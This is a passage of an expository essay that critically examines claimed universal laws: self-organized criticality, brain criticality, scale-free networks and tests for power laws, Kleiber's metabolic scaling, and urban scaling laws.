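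In a draft paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) asks how much of the detail is necessary. His model has about 2,000 simulated workers and takes almost all its information about a country from one input–output table. Firms start up where they see unmet demand and close when they run out of money. Over nine years, the model's forecasts of Austria's growth in the next year were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points, close to the 1.3 points typical of the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for advanced economies. In five years without a crisis the error was 0.42 points, but a forecaster can't know in advance which years those will be.

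Jaraiz comes close to reviving Holland's hope. He writes that the same code can coordinate robots on an assembly line or firms in an economy, because the way the agents organise themselves doesn't depend on what they are. But the rules that work for Austria don't yet work for neighbouring Germany, where his forecasts were too high by 3.7 points on average, more than the German economy usually grows in a year. His forecasts for France, made with the same rules, were too high by 2.8 points. He suspects that the model handles exports and household wealth badly, and he hopes that linking the simulated countries through trade will help.

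## Do power laws reveal a common mechanism?

The avalanches in Per Bak's sandpile model have sizes that follow a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Physicists found similar lines for earthquakes, extinctions and price changes, and from 1999 network scientists found them for the number of links per web page. Many of them took this similarity as evidence of a common cause, but it is weak evidence because several unrelated processes produce power laws. Many reported power laws also turned out to fit the data no better than other curves.

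### The sandpile

In 1987 Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, simulated a sandpile as a grid of squares. Grains land one at a time on random squares. A square that holds four grains topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost, and the next grain lands only when the toppling has stopped.

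If each square of a three-by-three grid holds three grains and one more lands in the middle, the middle square topples, then the four squares beside it, then the corners, then the middle again. These ten topplings send 12 of the 28 grains off the edge. The next grain to land in the middle causes no toppling, because the middle square is now empty.

Physicists already knew that power laws appear at critical points, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. But someone has to set the magnet's temperature, whereas the sandpile reaches its critical point by itself. Avalanches die out quickly while most squares hold few grains, so the pile fills up until most squares are nearly full and avalanches run to the edge and empty it. The pile therefore stays close to the point where each toppling sets off, on average, about one more. Bak and his colleagues called this *self-organized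 criticality*.

A short calculation shows why avalanches have no typical size of their own. In the long run, as many grains leave the pile as land on it. Each toppling moves grains one square in each direction, so a grain wanders at random, and the number of steps it needs to reach the edge grows with the square of the grid's width. On a grid 100 squares wide, each new grain must cause about 350 topplings on average, and on one twice as wide, about 1,400. Yet more than half of the grains cause none, so some avalanches must be very large. The calculation doesn't prove that the sizes follow a power law. The evidence for that came from simulations, in which the number of avalanches of a given size fell roughly in inverse proportion to that size. Larger simulations later found a steeper decline and some departures from a single exponent.

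The pile does need one thing from outside, which is that grains arrive slowly. If they rained down during the avalanches, separate avalanches would merge. Slow loading and fast release are therefore scope conditions, and Bak thought that much of nature met them:

- The Earth's crust builds up strain over centuries and releases it in seconds. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7, and on this view a large earthquake is just a small one that failed to stop.
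- In a 1993 model by Bak and Kim Sneppen, a change in one species can set off changes in the species around it, so a mass extinction needs no outside cause.
- Small shocks to individual firms could spread through orders and trades, producing large swings in an economy or a stock market.
- Brains might hold themselves at a critical point because signals there neither die out nor take over.

Bak called his 1996 book on the subject *How Nature Works*.

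### Sand, rice and fossils

In 1989 Heinrich Jaeger and colleagues at the University of Chicago slowly turned a drum of real grains and found that the avalanches were mostly of similar size and came at fairly regular intervals, instead of following the expected power law. Sand starts to slide at a steeper angle than the one at which it stops, so each large slide leaves a shallower slope that has to steepen again before the next.

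In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues in Oslo tested self-organized criticality in piles of rice. They fed grains slowly into a narrow gap between two upright sheets and measured the energy each avalanche released. For long grains, the energies followed a power law. For rounder grains, which roll and gather speed more easily, the distribution had a characteristic size. The results show that self-organized criticality can happen in a real pile, but that it depends on how the grains lose energy. This is a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to hold regardless of a system's parts.

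In 1997 Ricard Solé, Bak and others reported that extinctions in the fossil record fluctuate in a similar way on all timescales, as the theory suggested. But the team had filled gaps in the record by interpolation, and the following year James Kirchner and Anne Weil showed that interpolating between random numbers produces the same pattern. The sizes of extinctions don't confirm the theory either. The physicist Mark Newman built a model in which species don't affect each other at all, and each one dies out when some outside stress exceeds its tolerance. It also produces a power law, with an exponent close to the fossil one. The best-understood mass extinction, 66 million years ago, coincided with an outside stress, an asteroid impact.

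Self-organized criticality explained a pattern in earthquakes that seismologists had known since the 1940s, so the match is weak support for the theory. The original sandpile model also lacks aftershocks, which are among the most regular features of earthquakes. Large price changes are much more common than a bell curve predicts, but so many market models reproduce this that it hardly favours the sandpile model. Self-organized criticality failed as a law for all slowly loaded systems, though it held for some, including piles of long-grained rice.

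### Is the brain at a critical point?

Bak's idea has been pursued longest in neuroscience. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity, which they called neuronal avalanches, in slices of rat cortex. The number of bursts of a given size varied as the −3/2 power of that size. With arrays of 15, 30 and 60 electrodes, this power law held until the bursts were as large as the array. On average, activity at one place led to activity at one other.

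A *critical branching process* predicts both results. If each active site activates *m* others on average, the average burst involves 1/(1 − *m*) sites, which is 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *m* reaches 1, the average becomes infinite and the sizes follow a power law with exponent −3/2.

Later experiments gave other exponents. In *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) point out that the exponent often depends on the length of the time bins and on how much activity counts as a burst. In *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, Hesse and Gross (2014) found evidence of criticality in cell cultures, brain slices and anaesthetised animals, but inconsistent results in awake animals and people. When data from awake mice didn't fit, one of the researchers suggested to Quanta Magazine (2019)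 that the mice might have slept badly.

Researchers therefore looked for a stricter test. Let $\alpha_s$ be the exponent for the sizes of bursts, $\alpha_T$ the exponent for their durations, and *γ* the power with which average size grows with duration. At a critical point,

$$\frac{\alpha_T - 1}{\alpha_s - 1} = \gamma$$

A critical branching process has a size exponent of $\alpha_s$ = 1.5 and a duration exponent of $\alpha_T$ = 2, so a burst that lasts twice as long should be four times as large. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen said that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise" and called this relation the only true signature of criticality so far.

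The relation is not a reliable test of criticality. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) tested two simulated systems that are not critical, using the method of an earlier paper that had found the relation in many kinds of neural tissue. One system was a standard network model, and the other was a set of artificial neurons firing at random at a rate that drifts up and down. Both passed the test. They would fail if researchers could follow the curves out to very large bursts, but real recordings are too short for that. Destexhe and Touboul also asked how the critical state could explain good information processing if it appears in deeply anaesthetised animals and in cells in a dish. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (2022) describes their further objection that, in the same network model, the capacity to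 carry information changes in a single step at the transition, whereas the hypothesis requires it to peak there.

Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew nevertheless made the broadest claim yet in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025). After reviewing 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024, they argued that healthy brains tune themselves to criticality, and they attributed the long controversy to a choice of method unrelated to what the brain is doing. That explanation may be right, but if the choice of method can hide criticality, it can also make a system look critical when it isn't. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who kept a network's behaviour fixed and found that the time bins and other steps in the analysis could heavily distort the exponents.

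In the interview *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Hengen called criticality "truly the unifying mathematical principle that allows brains to work". He conceded that an animal pressing a lever for the 25,000th time is not near criticality, but said we should expect this because a practised movement doesn't require flexibility. This explanation is plausible, but if brains are critical except when they don't need to be, the hypothesis is testable only when someone specifies beforehand which tasks need criticality.

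Critics have long asked how a living brain could be exactly at a critical point. Shew replied that thousands of parameters control a brain, so the critical states fill a large volume. This isn't quite right, since critical states form a boundary, which has no volume, just as a border on a map has no area. His better reply is that the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from criticality, so a brain only has to be close.

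The most impressive evidence for a set-point comes from an experiment Hengen's group reported in 2019. When the researchers covered one of a rat's eyes, the power laws in its visual cortex broke down, then returned within about a day. Sipling and colleagues offer a rival explanation. Firing uses up a neuron's energy and chemical supplies, which recover slowly, so their levels act as a record of recent activity. In simulations, this record alone produces power laws over a wide range of recovery times, without a critical point. If the same thing happens in rats, the return of the power laws shows only that the record takes time to rebuild.

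Using a drug to gradually slow the recovery of supplies in a culture of neurons could help distinguish the two explanations, though nobody seems to have done this experiment yet. If criticality causes the power law, the drug should move the culture away from the critical point and quickly bend the power law into an exponential curve. On the rival account, the power law should survive over a wide range. Recent recordings also complicate the idea of one set-point. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. Power-law bursts are well established in neuroscience, but it is still undecided whether criticality causes them.

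### Networks in which the rich get richer

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported another power law, in the number of links each node in a network has, known as the node's *degree*. According to Holme's *Rare and everywhere* (2019), they looked at three networks and concluded that the pattern was "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". They called such networks *scale-free*. If the exponent is 3 (network scientists leave out the minus sign), nodes with 10 links are eight times as common as nodes with 20, and nodes with 1,000 are eight times as common as nodes with 2,000.

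Their explanation was *preferential attachment*. The network grows one node at a time, each newcomer makes *m* links, and it is more likely to link to nodes that already have many. After *t* steps the network has *mt* links, and their ends add up to a total degree of 2*mt*. A node with *k* links receives each new link with probability *k*/2*mt*, so on average

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = m\cdot\frac{k}{2mt} = \frac{k}{2t}$$

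A node that joined at step *s* with *m* links therefore has $k = m\sqrt{t/s}$. By the time the network has 10,000 nodes, the hundredth to join has ten times the links it started with. A node has more than *k* links if it joined before step $tm^2/k^2$, so the share of nodes with more than *k* links is $m^2/k^2$. The share with exactly *k* is the rate at which this falls:

$$P(k) \approx \frac{2m^2}{k^3}$$

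The exponent is 3 for every value of *m*. This prediction is precise, but researchers soon reported many networks with other exponents, and theorists changed the rule to match. If the chance of a new link is proportional to *k* + *a*, the exponent becomes 3 + *a*/*m*, which can take any value above 2. Before the idea got its name, Herbert Simon had analysed a similar process in 1955, and Derek de Solla Price had applied one to scientific citations in the 1970s.

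### How to test for a power law

For years, researchers mostly tested for power laws by plotting their data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, can easily pass this test. It is a parabola on those axes, but a wide one curves so gradually that it can look straight. If the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the slope changes only from −1.3 to −1.8 as the quantity rises from 10 to 1,000. Log-normals arise when many independent factors multiply together, which is common and does not involve avalanches or hubs.

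In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a procedure that replaced the ruler.

**Estimate the exponent and the cutoff.** Most power laws are supposed to hold only above some minimum, $x_{\min}$. Given the *n* values above it, the exponent that makes the data most probable is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

If the minimum is 10 and the values are 11, 13, 16, 25 and 80, the natural logarithms of each value divided by the minimum add up to 3.82, and *α* is 2.3. With five values, the standard error is about 0.6, so the true exponent could easily be 2 or 3. To choose the minimum, the procedure tries every candidate and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the data and the fitted curve.

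The formula gives an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law, so researchers also test the fit. A computer generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a power law to each in the same way, and counts how many lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. If fewer than 10% do, researchers reject the power law.

Passing the previous test only means that the data could have come from a power law. The last step is to fit a log-normal, an exponential and other curves to the same values and check, for each one, whether that curve or the power law makes the data more probable and whether the difference is too large to be luck.

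Clauset and his colleagues tried this on 24 datasets that others had described as power laws. Seven failed the second step, including Californian earthquakes, whose largest events are rarer than a pure power law allows. For most of the others, some alternative distribution fit about as well. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave thoroughly convincing support for a power law.

### Are scale-free networks rare?

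In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied the procedure to 928 network datasets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Many datasets contain several lists of degrees (a web page, for example, has both incoming and outgoing links), so Broido and Clauset graded each dataset by how many of its lists passed.

| Grade | Main requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative beats the power law, even if both fit badly | 46% |
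| Weakest | The power law passes the test of fit | 29% |
| Weak | It also covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | The exponent is also between 2 and 3, and no alternative beats it | 10% |
| Strongest | Nearly all the lists meet the Strong standard | 4% |
| Not scale-free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The often-quoted 52% of networks with the weakest evidence of scale-free structure is the Super-Weak figure from Broido and Clauset's 2018 preprint. A log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of datasets. No social network reached the Strong grade, while 28% of technological networks did. Leaving out the networks of fungi and slime moulds, which made up over a quarter of the collection and which arguably nobody expected to be scale-free, only raises the share in the top grade from 4% to 5%.

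Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that Broido and Clauset had tested for something no real network could be expected to show. They compared it to looking for Newton's laws in their pure form on an Earth with friction. Even preferential attachment doesn't give an exact power law. Without the approximation above, its formula has *k*(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2) in place of *k*³, which makes a large difference for nodes with few links. They preferred a definition that statisticians use for extreme events:

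$$P(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

Here *ℓ*(*k*) is any function that becomes nearly constant, in relative terms, when *k* is large. The logarithm is one example: doubling *k* from 10 raises it by 30%, but doubling *k* from a million raises it by only 5%. By this definition, they classified 49% of the undirected networks in their own collection as power-law networks.

The two sides disagree partly about what "power law" means. Broido and Clauset use it to describe the nodes a network has now, while Voitalov and colleagues use it to describe the limit the degrees would approach if the network grew forever. Holme sees two camps, one studying ideal objects and the other real ones, and suggests keeping both ideas under separate names.

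The infinite version is the right one for proving theorems. For example, a famous result says that any disease, however weakly infectious, can spread widely in a scale-free network with an exponent below 3, but this is strictly true only of infinite networks. As a claim about real networks, the infinite version can't be rejected by any test on finite data, because a distribution can have any shape up to a million links and still qualify. Voitalov and colleagues openly accept this. They also call their line between "power-law" and "hardly power-law" networks completely arbitrary. Even with their generous definition, about half of the undirected networks didn't clearly qualify. Barabási and Albert's claim that the pattern appears whatever the system therefore failed under either version.

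### The Internet's supposed Achilles' heel

In 2000 Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Barabási concluded that the Internet withstands random failures well but is vulnerable to targeted attacks. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so random failures do little harm. But a few hubs hold the network together, and an attacker who removes them can break it apart. On their map of the Internet, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random made hardly any difference, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the average number of steps between nodes. The idea spread to biology, and *Construction and analysis of protein–protein interaction networks* (2010) lists sensitivity to the loss of hubs among the properties of scale-free networks.

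The mathematics is correct for networks where the number of links at each node is fixed and the connections are otherwise random, but engineers don't connect routers at random. John Doyle, David Alderson and colleagues pointed out in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005) that a router can handle a limited amount of total traffic, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. The routers with the most links therefore sit at the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices. Those in the core have a few very fast links, with spare routes between them. Abilene, the network that connected American universities, was built this way.

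A small example shows why counting links isn't enough. Suppose ten core routers form a ring, and each connects to its own access router, which serves 50 homes. The access routers have 51 links each and the core routers have three. Destroying two access routers cuts off their 100 homes, but the other 400 can still reach each other.

The same machines can be connected differently, with the ten large routers in a ring. Each large router also serves 48 homes directly and connects to one small router, which serves two more. Every machine has as many links as before, but destroying two large routers on opposite sides of the ring cuts off 100 homes and splits the other 400 into two groups that can't communicate with each other.

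Doyle and colleagues made the same comparison with realistic limits on equipment. The network designed like a real provider's carried roughly a hundred times as much traffic as one with identical degrees that grew by preferential attachment. Removing the designed network's most connected routers mainly cut off local users.

The data behind the prediction were also poor. One common method of mapping the Internet, which records the addresses that messages pass through, can show a single machine as several or a whole network of switches as one giant hub. The map used in 2000 had a different problem. Each node was an organisation's entire network, so removing one would mean destroying equipment in many cities at once.

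Nobody has attacked all the hubs to see what happens, so the evidence against the prediction comes from engineering knowledge and simulation. That evidence is still strong enough to rate the prediction *failed*, at least for the physical Internet. Doyle and colleagues thought the real weaknesses lay in the rules by which networks trust each other's messages. In 2008, for example, a Pakistani telecom company trying to block YouTube within the country announced a false route, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours, although no hub had broken.

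### Many ways to make the same curve

Power laws are surprisingly easy to produce, yet people still cite them as evidence for grand claims. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) uses them to support the idea that gene networks, brains and ecosystems all operate near a critical point.

In 1957 the psychologist George Miller described the words a monkey would produce by typing at random. With 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word 27 times rarer. If the words are ranked by how common they are, frequency therefore varies as about the −1.01 power of rank. The exponent for real English is close to −1, even though people don't write by typing at random, so similar power laws can come from different mechanisms.

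The trick is to combine two exponentials, and it works for anything that grows at a steady rate and stops at a random time. If something starts at size 1 and grows at a rate *g*, it reaches size *x* after (ln *x*)/*g* years. If it has a constant risk *λ* of stopping, the chance that it gets that far is

$$e^{-\lambda(\ln x)/g} = x^{-\lambda/g}$$

If the rates of growth and stopping are both 5% a year, the exponent is −1. The formula applies equally to companies, bank accounts and colonies of bacteria, and does not require them to interact.

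Power laws can also come from careful design, rather than from self-organisation as in the sandpile model. In 1999 Jean Carlson and Doyle imagined a forester who cuts firebreaks most densely where sparks are most common. Most fires stay small, but a spark in an unlikely place burns a huge area, and the fire sizes can follow a power law.

Some power laws may have hardly any mechanism behind them. Ecologists have known since 1961 that when they count insects at many sites, the variance of the counts is proportional to a power of the mean. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (Ma and Taylor, 2025) reports that the same relation holds for share trading, earthquakes and prime numbers. No biological mechanism could explain all of these cases, and some mathematicians suspect that the explanation is a result like the central limit theorem, which accounts for bell curves.

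Many processes can produce the same distribution, so researchers have to observe a process as it unfolds to tell which one is at work. To test for preferential attachment, they follow a network as it grows and check whether a node with twice as many links gains new ones twice as fast. They can do this for citations because scientific papers carry dates and lists of references, and Broido and Clauset consider the evidence for preferential attachment in citation networks strong.

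## Do animals and cities follow the same scaling laws?

Power laws can also link two measurements of the same thing, such as an animal's mass and the energy it uses. Large animals use less energy per gram than small ones, and large cities tend to produce somewhat more per person than small ones. The physicist Geoffrey West helped to develop theories that attribute both patterns to the networks that connect cells or people. Both patterns hold on average, but animals don't share a single exponent, and the exponents for cities often depend on how researchers draw city boundaries and fit curves. The theories for animals and cities also have little in common except the form of their equations.

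### Kleiber's law

In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared the resting metabolic rates of 13 kinds of mammal, from 150 grams to 679 kilograms. A metabolic rate is the energy an animal uses per unit of time. Kleiber's data fit the relation

$$B = B_0 M^{b}$$

where *B* is the metabolic rate, *M* is body mass and *b* is close to 3/4. An animal with ten times the mass then uses 5.6 times the energy, so each gram uses only 56% as much.

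Nineteenth-century biologists had expected an exponent of 2/3, because a resting animal loses heat mainly through its skin. Doubling every length of a body gives it eight times the mass but only four times the skin area. With this exponent, an animal with ten times the mass uses 4.6 times the energy.

The 3/4 and 2/3 exponents are hard to tell apart unless the animals differ greatly in size. A 5-tonne elephant should use about 3,300 times as much energy as a 100-gram hamster if the exponent is 3/4, and about 1,400 times as much if it is 2/3.

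### A theory of blood vessels

In 1997 West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the smallest vessels, capillaries, are the same size in all mammals, and that evolution has minimised the energy the heart uses to pump blood.

Suppose every vessel splits into eight branches. Real vessels usually split into two, but eight keeps the numbers simple. Each branch is half as long as its parent, so that the network fills a three-dimensional body. The eight branches together have the same cross-section as their parent, which keeps the heart's pulses from reflecting at the junctions and wasting energy. The total cross-section is then the same at every level, so the volume of blood is that cross-section times the length of the path from the heart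 to a capillary.

A larger animal with eight times as many capillaries needs one more level of branching in its blood vessels. The network's total cross-section is eight times as large and the path through it is nearly twice as long, so it holds nearly 16 times as much blood. If blood is a fixed share of body mass, the animal is also nearly 16 times as heavy. If each capillary supplies energy at the same rate, the animal's metabolic rate is eight times as high. Since 16 to the power of 3/4 is 8, metabolic rate scales roughly as body mass to the power of 3/4.

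In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz found errors in this argument's step from minimal pumping energy to the shape of the network. For pulsing blood, the published equations imply vessel walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gives an exponent of 6/7. An exponent of 3/4 does follow if one assumes the equal cross-sections instead of deriving them. But it also requires a resting animal's energy use to be proportional to its number of capillaries, and not all capillaries deliver oxygen at rest.

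The exponent depends heavily on how the vessels branch. If the radii of the branches, each raised to a power *a*, add up to the parent's radius raised to the same power, the same reasoning gives

$$b = \frac{3a}{a+6}$$

Equal cross-sections mean that *a* is 2 and *b* is 3/4. In the smallest vessels, where friction matters most, the arrangement that uses the least energy has an *a* of 3, which makes *b* 1. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) also derives the exponent from the branching and the number of dimensions, but treats it as a limit on what the network can deliver rather than a property of the cells. This claim is more cautious, but such a limit should matter most when an animal is running, and Dodds and colleagues note that maximum metabolic rates seem to have an exponent closer to 1.

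*Exploration of Network Scaling* (2012) recounts that West, Brown and Enquist also applied their theory to organisms without blood vessels by treating them as having a "virtual" network. Nobody can measure the branches of a virtual network, so the exponent is nearly all that can be tested in those organisms.

### The measurements

Dodds and colleagues reanalysed the main collections of data on mammals and birds:

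| Data | Species | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's mammals | 13 | 0.738 |
| Brody's mammals | 35 | 0.718 |
| Heusner's mammals | 391 | 0.710 |
| – up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 |
| – above 10 kg | 34 | 0.877 |
| Bennett and Harvey's birds | 398 | 0.664 |

In the two largest collections, the data for birds and for mammals up to 10 kg are compatible with metabolic rate scaling as body mass to the power 2/3, but not 3/4. Heusner's data for mammals of all sizes rule out both exponents.

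The 3/4 exponent had become standard partly through habit. Samuel Brody's influential 1945 collection listed metabolic rates for 67 mammals, but 32 of the entries were not raw measurements, and most of those were calculated from earlier formulas. In 1960 Axel Hemmingsen drew a line with a slope of 0.73 through his own data because Kleiber and Brody had found that slope, without calculating which line fit best. Researchers then rounded 0.73 to the more convenient 3/4.

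The rise in the exponent above 10 kg is part of a general pattern. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues showed that the line for mammals curves upwards on logarithmic axes, so studies of larger animals find higher exponents. This counts against the 1997 theory, which predicts a steeper line for small animals than for large ones because small animals have proportionally more of their network in the narrow vessels where *b* is close to 1. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggested changes to the branching that would make the network fit. *Exploration of Network Scaling* reports that one altered network did almost as well as a freely fitted curve, but the researchers chose the changes after seeing the curve in the data.

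Other groups of organisms differ even more. John DeLong and colleagues reported in 2010 that metabolic rate rises faster than mass in bacteria, roughly in proportion to mass in single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and more slowly than mass in animals. Combining groups can also change the exponent. One study found an exponent of about 0.72 for perching birds and for all other birds separately, but 0.67 for both together. Perching birds are mostly small and have slightly warmer bodies, which raises the low-mass end of the combined line and flattens it.

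Some biologists have therefore stopped looking for a law of supply. Kozłowski, Konarzewski and Czarnoleski (2020), in *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, argue that the exponents only summarise the results of natural selection on many species. They propose that the risk of being killed affects how an animal divides its energy between growth, reproduction and maintenance, and that its metabolic rate evolves to match. In 2022 Craig White and colleagues reported that a model in which growth, reproduction and metabolism evolve together produces the exponents observed in animals. The model also predicts that human-caused environmental changes will lower the exponents. Testing this prediction would help distinguish the model from explanations based on fixed vessel geometry, which give no reason to expect such a change.

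In many groups, larger animals do use less energy per gram, and doctors and ecologists can use this pattern for rough estimates. But 3/4 is not a universal exponent. The network theory may still explain part of the pattern, but *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, a 2022 white paper, describes the relation between size and metabolism as "arguably, never explained".

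### From animals to cities

*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007), which West co-wrote, extended the approach to cities in the United States, Germany and China. It used the same equation, with population in place of mass, and found three groups of exponents. Products of social interaction, such as patents and serious crime, rose faster than population, with exponents of 1.27 and 1.16 respectively. Household needs such as water rose in proportion to population, and infrastructure rose more slowly.

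With an exponent of 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2.2, which is 11% more per person. (*Universities Scale Like Cities* gives the gain as about 15%, a common mistake.) With an exponent of 0.85, the same doubling multiplies infrastructure by 1.8, which is 10% less per person.

In *A unified theory of urban living*, Bettencourt and West (2010) compared economies of scale in cities with those in organisms, anthills and beehives, and suggested that similar networks produce them. They also wrote that "size is the major determinant of most characteristics of a city", and that history, geography and design matter less.

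In 2013 Bettencourt derived the exponents from a theory of how people meet. Suppose that *N* people live in an area *A*, that each person's income is proportional to the density *N*/*A*, and that each pays for journeys across the city, whose length is proportional to √*A*. If the city spreads out until the cost of travel matches income, its area is proportional to *N*^(2/3). Roads need only connect each person to the next, a distance proportional to √(*A*/*N*), so their total extent is

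$$N\sqrt{A/N} = \sqrt{AN} \propto N^{5/6}$$

If people meet on the roads, the number of encounters is proportional to *N*² divided by *N*^(5/6), or *N*^(7/6). The exponents 5/6 and 7/6, about 0.83 and 1.17, are close to the measured ones. But researchers had already published the measurements, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

### Where does a city end?

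A city's population depends on where one draws its boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) redrew the cities of England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. They varied the density that counts as urban and the share of commuters that makes a suburb part of a city. Most quantities they studied, including total income, were roughly proportional to population under every definition.

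Patents rose faster than population when Arcaute and colleagues included every city above 10,000 people, but when they counted only those above 50,000, the data were compatible with patents rising in proportion to population. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest. London also did better than its size predicted on most measures, so Arcaute and colleagues suggest that it belongs to a system of world cities. That is plausible, but it means a country's largest city may not follow the same law as the others.

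The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical model. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five models to 15 datasets. The exponent for cinema attendance in European cities was 1.46 by the usual method, which assumes the same percentage scatter in small and large cities, but 1.00 when they let the scatter vary with size. The usual method also gives a small town as much weight as a city of millions, although half of all Brazilians live in 201 of the country's 5,565 municipalities. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, a model dominated by small towns gave an exponent of 0.61, while one that weighted every person equally gave 1.04.

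Leitão and colleagues concluded that four of the 15 quantities rose faster than population, three rose more slowly and four rose in proportion. The results for the other four were inconclusive. All three datasets on economic output were among those that rose faster than population, so the claim that larger cities produce more per person is better supported than the rest of the 2007 pattern.

### How much does size explain?

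Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, re-examined economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas and found that total output scaled as population to the power 1.12. Population accounted for 96% of the variation in total output (on a logarithmic scale), but Shalizi calculated that it would account for 94% even if output per person had nothing to do with city size. This is because a city with twice as many people would still usually produce about twice as much.

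Population accounted for only 24% of the variation in output per person. Knowing a city's size typically lets one predict its output per person to within 26%, compared with 30% when guessing the same figure for every city. The power law and a curve that levels off fit the data equally well.

Shalizi then controlled for the share of output from four specialised industries: information technology, finance, professional services and company management. In the 133 cities with complete figures, size no longer made any detectable difference. This fits an old theory in economic geography that rare services cluster in a few central places because they need many customers.

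*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), which defends the theory, calls this kind of analysis "a redundant exercise" because larger cities have more kinds of industry as a consequence of their size. This is a fair reply if size attracts the industries, since removing their effect would also remove part of the effect of size. But some cities have banks and head offices for historical reasons, and Shalizi's figures come from a single year, so they can't show whether the size or the industries came first. They do show that a large city without those industries has no detectable advantage.

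### Do cities follow the curve as they grow?

Bettencourt told Scientific American, in *If You Can Make it There*, that the scaling laws give some suggestion of how "your city will behave as it grows". But comparing different cities at one date doesn't establish how any one of them will grow. Suppose one city has 1 million people on 100 square kilometres and another 4 million on 250. Between the two, area scales with population to the power 0.66, which suggests that cities get denser as they grow. But if the smaller city adds suburbs at its present density, it will cover 400 square kilometres when it reaches 4 million.

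*From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) tested whether individual cities follow the scaling law fitted to all of them together, using traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all the cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36, so doubling the number of car commuters should multiply the total delay by 2.6. But in the 31 cities that individually followed a power law, the average exponent was 2.46, which implies 5.5 times the delay. In about 40% of the cities, the relationship between commuters and delay changed over time, usually abruptly. For example, delay per commuter in Birmingham, Alabama, rose steeply until 1998 and then stayed almost constant.

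*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports an even wider gap for wages. The exponent across 363 American metropolitan areas was 1.13 in 2006, but the exponents for individual areas tracked from 1969 to 2015 averaged 4 to 5.

Defenders have a good answer to the result for wages. In 2020 Bettencourt and colleagues pointed out that wages also rise for reasons unrelated to a city's growth, such as new technology. If wages rise everywhere by a rate *η* a year and a city's population grows at a rate *γ*, the exponent for that city over time is roughly

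$$\beta_{\text{city}} \approx \beta + \frac{\eta}{\gamma}$$

Suppose *β* is 1.13, there is a general 3% rise in wages, and a city's population grows by 1%. The city would have an exponent of 4.13 even if size affected wages exactly as the scaling law says. An average of 4 to 5 is therefore weak evidence against the law.

A better test removes the national trend first. According to Marquis and Barthelemy, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues did this for more than 5,000 Brazilian cities in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (2020). The exponents for individual cities over time then clustered around the exponent measured across cities for economic output, but not for the length of water pipes.

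The defenders' answer works less well for land. When Marquis and Barthelemy compared 19 cities with one another, area scaled with population with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, about what Bettencourt's theory requires. But over time, each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population, though in some cities the ratio changed once. A general trend towards more space per person could hide the effect of size, but it would have to cancel that effect almost exactly in cities that grew at very different rates. The sample is small, but the results contradict the first step of the 2013 derivation if that step describes how a city grows.

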